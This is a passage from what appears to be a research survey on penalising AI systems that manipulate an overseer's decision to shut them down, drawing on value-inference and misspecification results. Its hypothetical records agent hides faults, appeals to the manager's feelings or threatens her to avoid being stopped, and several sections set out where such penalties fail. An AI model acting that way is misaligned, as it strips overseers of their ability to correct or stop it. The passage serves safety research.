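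Asking has another drawback if the AI that asks is the one the overseer may shut down. When the records agent asks the manager how much duplicate patients matter to her, the question may make her think about duplicates and change her decision. It would be safer for someone else to ask her before the agent starts work.

Statistical tests can also show that the noisy-rationality formula is wrong without identifying the missing feature. When people choose among several options, the formula implies that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tested this by asking people which of several foods was most similar to a given food. They found that even the formula's best fit to the answers left errors too large to be due to chance. This held even for randomly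 assembled questions, and differences between participants did not seem to explain it.

The same error could affect a shutdown penalty when the overseer gets a new option, although overseeing an AI is very different from judging foods. Suppose the manager stops the agent 30% of the time and lets it continue 70% of the time. The designer then adds a pause button, which the manager uses exactly when she would previously have stopped the agent. If the designer knows that the manager pauses the agent 30% of the time, the formula predicts that pauses replace 30% of the stops and 30% of the decisions to continue, leaving a stop rate of 21%. The real stop rate is zero, so the agent gets a false 21-point penalty for a change that the designer made.

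The formula may also be least accurate for unusual decisions. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of random errors in human ratings of words and images, found that the error distribution the formula assumes was a practical approximation for 60% to 80% of the data but fitted less well at the extremes. An overseer may rarely see the kind of fault that requires a shutdown, so a model that fits her everyday decisions could still give a bad baseline when such a fault occurs.

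All these tests also depend on when the designer collects the data. If the agent has been manipulating the manager for months, a model fitted to her recent decisions may predict them very well, and the designer would then use the manipulated stop rate as the baseline.

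## Why behaviour alone cannot show what an overseer values

The tests in the previous section check a human model against people's decisions, but a designer cannot infer people's values from their decisions without assuming something about how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is true even if the designer knows what people would do in every possible situation. So a designer might predict exactly when an overseer will stop an AI but be unable to tell whether the AI manipulated her.

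### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour using two hidden parts. The reward, R, is what she wants, written as a score for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the more or less rational process that turns her wants into actions, and it contains all her biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, π, which is what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward fit her behaviour if p(R) = π.

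Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Suppose the practice manager stops the records agent whenever its log lists more than ten errors. Her behaviour is consistent with wanting accurate records and being good at protecting them, but it is equally consistent with wanting the records ruined and being very bad at ruining them.

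By the same theorem, any planner that can produce her behaviour does so when paired with some reward, so a designer who assumes the wrong planner can still fit her behaviour perfectly.

Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious because watching a rational person in more environments narrows down what she wants. If nobody knows how rational she is, watching her in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward consistent with her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

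### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They construct three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate, that are almost as simple by this measure as any explanation can be.

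In one explanation, the manager wants nothing, and her planner just carries out the ten-error rule. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does. Each action the rule prescribes earns her 1 point, any other action earns 0, and she always takes the action that earns the most points immediately. The last explanation reverses this, so each action she takes loses her a point and she always picks the lowest-scoring option.

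Each of these degenerate explanations takes only a few more lines of code than her policy. Any explanation that fits also contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the policy, so the degenerate ones are close to the shortest possible length. This assumes a reasonable programming language, in which the few extra operations are short, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

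A designer who accepted a degenerate explanation would have no basis for penalizing manipulation. The manager's policy includes her reaction to everything the AI might say, and in all three explanations she gets the same score at every step whatever she does, so nothing the AI talks her into can make her worse off.

A fourth construction reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation. The new planner treats any reward as the original planner would treat its negative, so it produces her real behaviour when given the negative of her real reward. If the sensible explanation is that she wants accurate records and usually protects them, the reversed one is that she wants them ruined and usually fails. The reversal adds very little code. A penalty based on the reversed reward would punish the AI for helping her and reward it for deceiving her.

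Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude the degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the explanation in which she wants nothing. It doesn't exclude the other two either if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because every degenerate explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination that uses one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

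All of this is proved, given a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with only informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and even with themselves. After thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

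These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but it could still be the shortest. If a person really produces her behaviour by pursuing rewards with a flawed planner, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain that reward and planner. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, since they would have to include that program. However, the sensible explanation has to specify how irrational she is in every situation, while the degenerate ones make her equally rational or irrational everywhere. Unless a short program can infer her biases from her behaviour, the sensible explanation has to be longer.

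The reversed explanation remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. A simplicity rule usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of code, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter explanation by about a thousand to one. But the choice of programming language may determine which explanation is shorter, and that choice is a poor reason to believe that the manager wants accurate records.

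### Manipulation as overriding

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and rewards to define manipulation. An AI overrides a person when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly on her own reward. Their examples of overriding range from misleading advertisements to forced brain surgery. An informative advertisement also changes what people buy, but it doesn't override them because it helps them get what they want.

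The model has two copies of the world. In one, the AI leaves the person alone, and in the other, it makes her pursue a reward of its choosing. Her planner may be rational in both copies or only when the AI leaves her alone. Her reward may be the same in both copies or switch to the AI's choice after it intervenes. Three of the four combinations fit her behaviour.

Suppose the records agent is damaging files, and the manager would stop it if it didn't try to influence her. The agent tells her how disappointed the receptionist will be if the records aren't ready, and she lets it continue.

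| | She still wants it stopped | She now wants it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| **She still decides rationally** | Does not fit, because she would have stopped it | Fits: the appeal changed what she wants |
| **The appeal overrode her judgement** | Fits: she acted against her own wishes | Fits: by luck, she was pushed into what she now wants |

All three readings that fit would produce the same log. Observing more evenings would not distinguish between them, because they all predict that she stops the agent when there is no appeal and lets it run when there is one.

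Armstrong and Mindermann measure overriding by regret, which is how much less reward the person gets from the agent's action than from the best action it could have taken. Suppose a manager wants the agent stopped, and stopping it is worth 0 to her while letting it continue is worth −4. If silence leads to the agent being stopped and an appeal leads to it continuing, the appeal has a regret of 4 and counts as overriding. But if the appeal changes what she wants, so that continuing is worth +4 to her, it has no regret. Silence then has a regret of 4, so the agent would have overridden her by saying nothing.

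This odd result arises because the definition has no natural default, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. An AI that fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. This has one advantage for a shutdown penalty. An AI that hides a fault leaves the manager worse off than an honest report would, so its silence counts as overriding her. The definition also covers threats. If the AI threatens to report the manager for stopping it, giving in may be her most rational response, but she is still worse off than if it had made no threat.

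The definition doesn't cover lies that turn out well. If the manager is about to stop useful work because she is in a hurry, and the agent invents a story that changes her mind, she gets the outcome she wants and the regret is zero. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model leaves out self-determination and mental integrity. A designer who thinks the overseer has a right to make her own mistakes would need to add a separate rule against deceiving her.

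### Why an AI gains by overriding an irrational person

Suppose continuing is worth 2 points to the manager and her β is 2, so she mistakenly stops the agent 26.9% of the time. If the agent doesn't interfere, she gets 1.46 points on average. If it could make her always let it continue, she would get 2. An AI that aims only to maximize her reward therefore has a reason to take the decision away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the case Milli and colleagues made for disobeying irrational orders.

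If the AI is wrong about the overseer's reward, it sees an even larger gain from preventing her from stopping it. Suppose continuing is worth −2 to her but the AI believes it is worth +2. She stops the AI 73.1% of the time, and it treats every stop as a mistake. It expects that preventing these stops will raise her reward by 1.46 points, when doing so will actually lower it by 1.46.

An AI may gain by overriding even a perfectly rational person if it is slightly unsure what she wants. Suppose it is 99% sure that she has her ordinary wants, which score at most 10, and sees a 1% chance that she really wants whatever it makes her pursue. It could then make her pursue something very easy, such as watching the progress bar, which would score 1,000 in the unlikely case and 5 on her ordinary wants. The expected score is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which beats leaving her alone. Armstrong and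 Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for its tiny probability.

Penalizing regret would not stop such an AI. If V is the score the AI expects an action to earn on her reward, and V* is the best score it could achieve, its penalized score is:

V − λ(V* − V) = (1 + λ)V − λV*

The last term is the same for every action, so the penalty does not change how the AI ranks actions, however large λ is. An AI that maximizes its estimate of the overseer's reward never expects to incur a penalty based on the same estimate. The penalty could change the behaviour of an AI with a separate task reward, but it would be only as good as the designer's estimate of what the overseer wants.

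### Predicting a decision and judging it

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and can therefore predict what she will do. A designer with that knowledge could look up how often the manager stops the agent when it is silent and how often she stops it after each message. The difference between these rates is the agent's effect on her decision, and the designer can calculate it without assuming anything about her values.

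A method can also predict decisions well while getting the values behind them wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares, and trained neural networks to infer what they wanted. One version learned the planner and the rewards together, without assuming that people were close to rational. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves. A second version, which had first learned the planner from grids with known rewards, predicted 62%. But acting on the rewards that the first version inferred earned less than 3% of the best possible score, compared with 87% for the second.

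*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar distinction in economics between models that only summarize behaviour and models that infer preferences. A summary can predict the effect of a new policy if past policies varied enough, but it can't show whether people would be better off, and it is unreliable for policies with no close precedent. Denmark, for example, had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales gave little idea of what a tax cut would do. Economists had to estimate what car buyers wanted before they could predict the effects of a cut.

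An overseer who has never worked without the AI's messages presents the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has sent the manager a cheerful report every evening since the practice installed it, and she has always let the agent run. Her past decisions don't show whether she trusts the agent or is persuaded by the report. If she trusts the agent, she would let it run without the report too, and the right baseline is a stop rate near zero. If the report persuades her, the right baseline might be near 100%.

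*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far an AI agent's past behaviour narrows down what it will do in a new situation. In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Everything observers have seen is consistent with the AI believing that treatment B has an 80% chance of success and treatment A 20%, but also with it believing that B has a 40% chance and A 80%. Past behaviour narrows B's advantage over A to between −40 and +80 percentage points, but it doesn't show which treatment the AI will choose. The paper assumes that the AI always takes the action it believes is best, whereas overseers make mistakes, so predicting them is unlikely to be easier.

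For the manager, a few evenings with the reports switched off would fill the gap, at least for evenings like those. No number of evenings would show whether she was wrong to let a report persuade her. The penalties discussed so far differ in how much they depend on each kind of knowledge:

| Penalty | What the designer has to predict | What the designer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-decision | Her stop rate without the AI's influence | Nothing, but honest persuasion may incur a penalty |
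| Model-only | Her stop rate with and without each message | Nothing, with the same drawback |
| Informed baseline | Her stop rate when she has the relevant facts | Which facts she ought to have |
| Bypassing the overseer | What she would decide if asked | Which of those decisions would be mistakes |
| Overriding | What she would do after each action the AI could take | What she values |

The penalty for bypassing the overseer belongs near the bottom because its size depends on how often her decisions go against her values. If 88% of her decisions are right assuming she wants accurate records, only 12% are right assuming she wants the records ruined.

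A designer can therefore use the observed-decision penalty without settling what the overseer values, as long as someone has watched her decide without the AI's influence.

### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. The blog post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two explanations of the same behaviour.

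Regret, in the ordinary sense, is one source of such assumptions. If the manager says the next morning that she knew she was making a mistake when she let the agent run, most people would take that as evidence that her judgement failed and her wishes hadn't changed. But her remark is also behaviour, which a suitable planner could explain too, so it is evidence about her values only if the designer assumes that people's regrets are usually sincere. The agent could also spoil this evidence by reassuring her before anyone asks.

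People also share ideas about what should affect a decision, and in the post's view much of rationality is a theory about what shouldn't. In anchoring experiments, people offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. The post compares this with a seller who raises people's offers by complimenting them and lowers them by insulting them, either privately or in a broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour could be the same in each case, but the post treats the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of public insults as perfectly rational, and the effect of private insults as somewhere in between.

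The appeal about the receptionist is a hard case by this standard. Concern for a colleague may be one of the manager's values, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should affect a decision about patient records. If the agent had instead swayed her by printing a large meaningless number at the top of its report, nearly everyone would call its effect on her a bias.

Asking people can only partly settle such questions, because they may lie or misunderstand themselves. A database that labels their answers as honest or dishonest has the same problem, because the labels are also human answers. The post suggests that people should first choose the emotions and stories about themselves that they think matter, then train an AI to interpret their answers in those terms. It acknowledges that different cultures would choose differently.

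For shutdown, an overseer could make some of the choices in advance. The manager might agree with the designer that the agent may tell her about errors, backups and deadlines but may not mention anyone's feelings. This rule would still be a normative assumption, but she would have made it herself, before the agent had a reason to influence her.

### Evidence about how a person reasons

Two people may make the same choice for opposite reasons, and looking at how they reached it can reveal the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in another appendix. Alice holds two kings. With the cards on the table, she has a full house that loses to only one hand Bob could have. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls.

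When Alice calls Bob's bet in poker, she may want to win the money and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

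This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else. The problem is harder with a person, because nobody has labelled the parts of her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in real life one could watch Alice when she already knows Bob's cards, but any conclusion from that would again rely on normative assumptions.

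A designer can collect weaker evidence about the manager by recording what she looks at before she decides. If she opens the error log and checks the backups after the appeal, she is probably weighing the merits. If she rereads the line about the receptionist and goes straight to "continue", the appeal probably swayed her. Both conclusions assume that people weigh what they look at. Even if they do, the recording shows only what influenced her, and someone still has to decide whether it should have.

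### Learning biases from data

A designer could try to learn the person's planner instead of assuming a particular one. The theorem means that this can't work without some assumptions, and Shah and colleagues tested two sets. Both include the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One set adds that she is close to rational, and the other adds that the designer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

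Across 12 kinds of simulated people, acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 90% of the best possible score when the network had learned from tasks with known rewards, and 86% when it had started from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Networks trained throughout on the assumption of noisy rationality earned 80%, and those trained on the assumption of perfect rationality earned 67%. However, the network was an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner earned 98%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imperfect planning outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases, at least until such networks improve.

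For shutdown, the known tasks could be drills in which everyone agrees on the right decision. But Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. The manager, for example, may be more careful in a drill than when she is hurrying to catch a train.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They prove that with enough data their method makes the best possible inference, even from behaviour that is far from rational. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. However, the method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and people must behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in those examples. An AI that finds a new way to manipulate its overseer breaks the second condition, so the method would be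 least reliable in the cases that matter most for a penalty.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in the way a chosen model assumes. Training overseers to decide more predictably would make a baseline easier to estimate. But the designer would have to assume that the training changes how overseers express their values and not the values themselves, and behaviour alone couldn't confirm that either.

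A designer can also run experiments on the person. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but may misread them. If she mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to her to work 70% of the time. She then chooses exactly like an unbiased person whose option really works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two people apart. Seeing the real results as well lets the observer distinguish them.

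Another example is confirmation bias, in which a person who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. An observer can test for this by making the option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased person gives up on it while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two reliably. The same test can miss biases that don't depend on what the person already believes. It also assumes that both people choose by the same known learning rule, so it distinguishes between only two of the many planners that the theorem allows.

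Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive. They would prohibit fabricated results, and they want any tests to be low-stakes, to have people's consent and to produce verifiable evidence. An AI that invented faults to find out how its overseer reacts would also be manipulating her. If the manager agrees to be tested, someone other than the records agent should run the tests on dummy files and report only genuine results to her.

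## How far small errors in a human model mislead inference about values

A designer's assumptions about how an overseer makes decisions will never be exactly right. Since 2020, researchers have proved that small errors in a human model cause only small errors in the inferred values under some conditions, but can cause large ones under others.

### A small bias in the worst possible place

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that infers a person's values by maximum likelihood, like the simulated robot of Milli and colleagues, but with a slightly wrong model of her. The paper measures the model's error by its KL divergence from her real behaviour, which is zero when the two agree and grows as the model predicts her actions less well.

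Their first theorem says that for any set of recorded actions and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible values allows. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error.

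In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know whether she likes high or low numbers. She picks one very close to 1, so the learner concludes that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, and the learner's model of her is accurate except that she is a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around her actual choice. If that interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk changes her choice probabilities by less than 0.1 percentage points.

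The construction needs a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply to a manager who can only stop an agent or let it continue. Hong and colleagues also think it unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. That is less reassuring if an AI is influencing the person, because the agent could flatter the manager on exactly the evenings the designer records, whereas a natural quirk doesn't depend on which evenings those are.

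### When the error stays in proportion

Their main theorem is more encouraging. Under two assumptions, it limits the average error:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here, c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the values move away from the best ones. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between predicted and real probabilities, so halving that gap roughly halves the limit on the error in the values.

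The theorem assumes that, under the correct human model, exactly one set of values fits the recorded behaviour best. This assumption fails if the overseer has never ordered a stop. If β is 1, a u of 6 fits 200 evenings without a stop well, a u of 10 fits them better, and a u of 20 fits them better still. There is no best estimate unless the designer sets an upper limit on u.

The other assumption is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the person's values, must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. So once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but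 not in between.

The noisy-rationality formula meets this assumption if u is bounded, but c becomes very small when the stakes are high. With β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 19 if u lies between −2 and 2, and about 811 if it lies between −6 and 6. A KL divergence of 0.01 could then shift the estimate by up to 0.44 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

Suppose the manager's value for continuing, u, is 6, so the formula predicts that she will stop the agent on 0.25% of evenings. She also occasionally presses the wrong button, which raises the actual rate to 1%. A designer who ignores these slips would infer that u is 4.6. If she were indifferent (u = 0), the same extra 0.75 percentage points would shift the estimate by only 0.03. Rare decisions are thus poor evidence about values unless the human model is very accurate.

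An AI's influence can violate log-concavity. Suppose the agent appeals to the manager's feelings only when the value she places on continuing, u, is below −3, and the appeal adds 3 to the value she perceives. As she minds the damage more, her stop rate rises to 95%, drops to 50% when the appeals begin, and then rises again. A stop rate of 73% therefore fits both u = −1 and u = −4. A designer who doesn't know about the appeals will infer −1.

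The theorem also averages the model's errors over the situations the person meets, which can hide a large error in a rare one. Suppose the model is perfect except on one night in 200, when it predicts a 98.2% chance of a stop and the real chance is 11.9%. The average KL divergence is only 0.016. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a related bound for errors from estimating behaviour with limited data, which depends on how well the data cover the relevant situations.

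For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which is how much a person values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. This bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is about 67.

Small errors in the human model did less harm in all their tests, where they led to small errors in the inferred values. In three simulated grids, a person could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer one worth 1, and 30% of moves did not go as intended. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the system had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded moves by players who misjudged the engines or were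 still learning.

The researchers then recorded ten real people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this imitation into the learner's model, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily.

These results are encouraging but limited. Each test had only one unknown number, and nobody was trying to influence the players. Each blend also moved the model directly towards the right answer, which a designer improving a human model can't count on.

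*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people treat their behaviour as fixed over time. It instead infers preferences from someone who is still learning. A new overseer is still learning, since she may need months to find out which warnings matter.

### Errors that leave no trace in behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors leave the inferred values good enough to act on. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the best course of action if the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. But it can rank all courses of action correctly only if its model of the person is right except for the value of β, and β must be the same in every situation.

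Suppose the manager considers damage to billing records and damage to patient files equally bad, with a u of −2 for each. She usually hears about billing problems when she is in a hurry, with a β of 2, and about patient files when she has time, with a β of 0.5. A designer who assumes a β of 1 in both cases infers values of −1 for billing records and −4 for patient files. He correctly concludes that she dislikes both kinds of damage, but thinks she minds damage to patient files four times as much.

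A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors at all, apart from a possible exception for a single situation with two options.

The 2022 paper left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that it gives no useful guarantee. The distance between two sets of values runs from 0, when both rank every course of action the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated values are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee that the values it infers are less than 0.5 from the true ones.

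Suppose that letting the agent run gives the manager 980 points tonight but takes away 1,000 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.98, the gain and loss cancel. A learner that assumes this factor can therefore add both to its estimate of her values without changing any of its predictions. If her real factor is 0.97, however, the pair is worth 10 points to her, and scaling up both amounts increases this difference without limit.

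The same holds for mistakes about what a person expects her actions to do. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that stopping the agent has a 50% chance of destroying work worth 10 points. Continuing is worth −3 to her, but this belief makes it seem worth +2, so she stops the agent only 12% of the time. A designer who assumes she knows that stopping is safe infers that she wants the agent to continue.

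A model can also predict behaviour with arbitrarily small error and still get the sign of a person's values wrong. With β = 1, a manager who values continuing at +0.04 stops the agent 49% of the time, and one who values it at −0.04 stops it 51% of the time.

These are worst cases, and few overseers have values in which enormous gains and losses almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived pair of values is enough to defeat a guarantee, and that ruling out implausible values might restore it. The results about discounting and expectations also don't apply to a one-off choice between stopping and continuing if it has no later consequences, but most shutdown decisions have some, even if they only affect the next day's work.

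In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine and extend these results. They criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best fit, which most real problems lack, and for leaving it unclear when log-concavity holds. They also object to comparing values by squared distance, because doubling all of a person's values puts them far from the originals by that measure without changing how she ranks anything, while two tiny, opposite values are close together.

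That objection is weaker for a penalty based on stop rates. With β = 1, a u of 2 gives a stop rate of 11.9% and a u of 4 gives 1.8%, although both rank the options the same way. Values of +0.04 and −0.04 rank the options in opposite orders but give almost the same stop rate. Squared distance is therefore better suited to setting a baseline than ranking is. The ranking matters more if the penalty depends on whether the AI made the overseer worse off.

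An appendix to the more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a favourable result for a person who is noisily rational but slightly mistaken about the goal. It proves that the inferred values work about as well in a new environment as the person's own slightly mistaken ones, apart from the usual error due to limited data, so a small mistake of this kind doesn't grow into a large one.

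### Bias mistaken for noise

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed this in 2021 in *Human irrationality*, using 20 small random worlds with 64 possible sets of rewards. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths and gave the learner the correct model of each. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds revealed more than perfect rationality did, at their most informative strength. Noise did so at a β of 0.1. (The paper uses the inverse, so it gives this value as 10.)

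Their driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences were, so her behaviour revealed only 0.3% of the information needed to identify those preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour revealed about 50%.

A perfectly rational manager always stops an agent whether letting it continue is worth −1 or −4 to her, so her decisions don't show how much she minds. If she is noisy, with a β of 1, she stops it 73.1% of the time in the first case and 98.2% in the second. But the designer can use this difference only if he knows that her mistakes are random and how common they are.

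When the learner instead assumed ordinary noise, with a β of 0.1, its inferences were much worse. The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of irrationality. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

Suppose stopping the agent loses the manager 1 point tonight, while letting it run does 5 points of damage next week. Letting it run is worth −4 to her overall, but she thinks only about tonight, so she values it at +1. With β = 1, she stops the agent 27% of the time. A designer who assumes only ordinary noise in her choices concludes that the damage doesn't matter to her at all. If he knew she was short-sighted, he would realize that he can't infer from these decisions how much she minds the damage, and he could ask her.

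### Options the overseer did not know about

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

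"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" tested what happens when a robot infers a person's values from her choice but is wrong about which options she had. The tests used four simulated grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each of five types of mistake. The median loss was zero for every type, because the robot usually chose an equally good route anyway. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one that she lacked. It was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the list included a better option that she lacked but omitted some of hers.

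In the worst of these cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. She had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the other bad route and included shorter, safer ones that she couldn't take. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

The practice manager could be misunderstood in the same way. Suppose the records agent also sends appointment reminders, which are worth 3 points to her, but its merging does 5 points of damage. A partial shutdown would stop the merging and keep the reminders, but she doesn't know this is possible. She compares a full stop, worth 0, with letting the agent continue, worth −2, and orders a full stop.

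If the designer believes that she considered all three options, he concludes that she rejected the partial shutdown because she doesn't want the reminders. He may still correctly infer that she dislikes the damage. Now suppose he also wrongly believes that practice rules didn't allow her to let the agent continue. He then thinks she chose between a full and a partial stop, which differ only in the reminders, so he can infer from her choice only whether she wants them, and he wrongly infers that she doesn't.

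Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes about which options a person had cancel out on average if they are equally likely in either direction and the person would have made the same choice regardless. They suggest a robot should assume a long list of options rather than a short one. That wouldn't help here, because the designer's list is already too long. It would be better to show the manager every option each time she decides.

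### Which errors raise the penalty and which lower it

An error about values may do no harm while conditions stay the same. The designer who thinks the short-sighted manager doesn't mind the damage still correctly predicts that she will stop the agent on 27% of evenings like the ones he observed. But the error can mislead him when he uses the inferred values to predict her decisions in new conditions.

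The table applies the observed-decision penalty, which charges the agent only when the real stop rate is below the predicted one. It uses the examples above, with β = 1:

| What the designer missed | New condition | Predicted stop rate | Real stop rate without influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sometimes stops good work by a slip | The work is worth 5 points less than usual | 60% | 27% | False penalty of 33 points |
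| She didn't know about the partial shutdown | Someone tells her about it | 88% | 5% | False penalty of 83 points |
| She is short-sighted | The damage appears the same evening | 27% | 98% | 71 points of manipulation free |
| She thought that a stop might destroy work | She learns that stops are safe | 12% | 95% | 83 points of manipulation free |
| The agent was already appealing to her feelings | The appeals stop | 73% | 98% | 25 points of manipulation free |

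Ignoring the manager's slips can make the predicted stop rate too high or too low. It could be too low if the slips were failures to stop harmful work.

In the partial-shutdown case, the designer can remove the false penalty by counting partial stops as stops. The agent could still gain by not mentioning the partial option, because the manager would stop the merging, in full or in part, 99% of the time if she knew about it, compared with 88% if she didn't. As with the hidden log summary, a designer who believes the manager already knows would not penalize the omission.

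A penalty based on harm to the overseer can fail even when conditions stay the same. The designer who misunderstands the short-sighted manager thinks continuing is worth +1 to her, so an agent that talks her out of stopping seems to have helped her, when it has actually left her 4 points worse off.

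## A recommender system penalized for shifting its users' preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built and tested a penalty for influencing people. They applied it to a recommender system, which chooses what people watch or read, and their work did not involve shutdown. A recommender that learns to maximize long-term engagement can gain by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Like a penalty for interfering with shutdown, a penalty for such changes requires a baseline, which here is what people would have liked without the system's influence.

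### How the penalty works

The method starts with records of what the system offered each user and what she picked. Her preferences are hidden, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate them. They feed the estimates into a choice model, a formula for how people pick from a list given what they like, and adjust the network until the predicted picks match the real ones. The designer has to supply the choice model, which here is the noisily rational formula extended to many options, but the network learns from the data how preferences change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the other common approach is to use an existing model of these changes from psychology or from research on how opinions spread.

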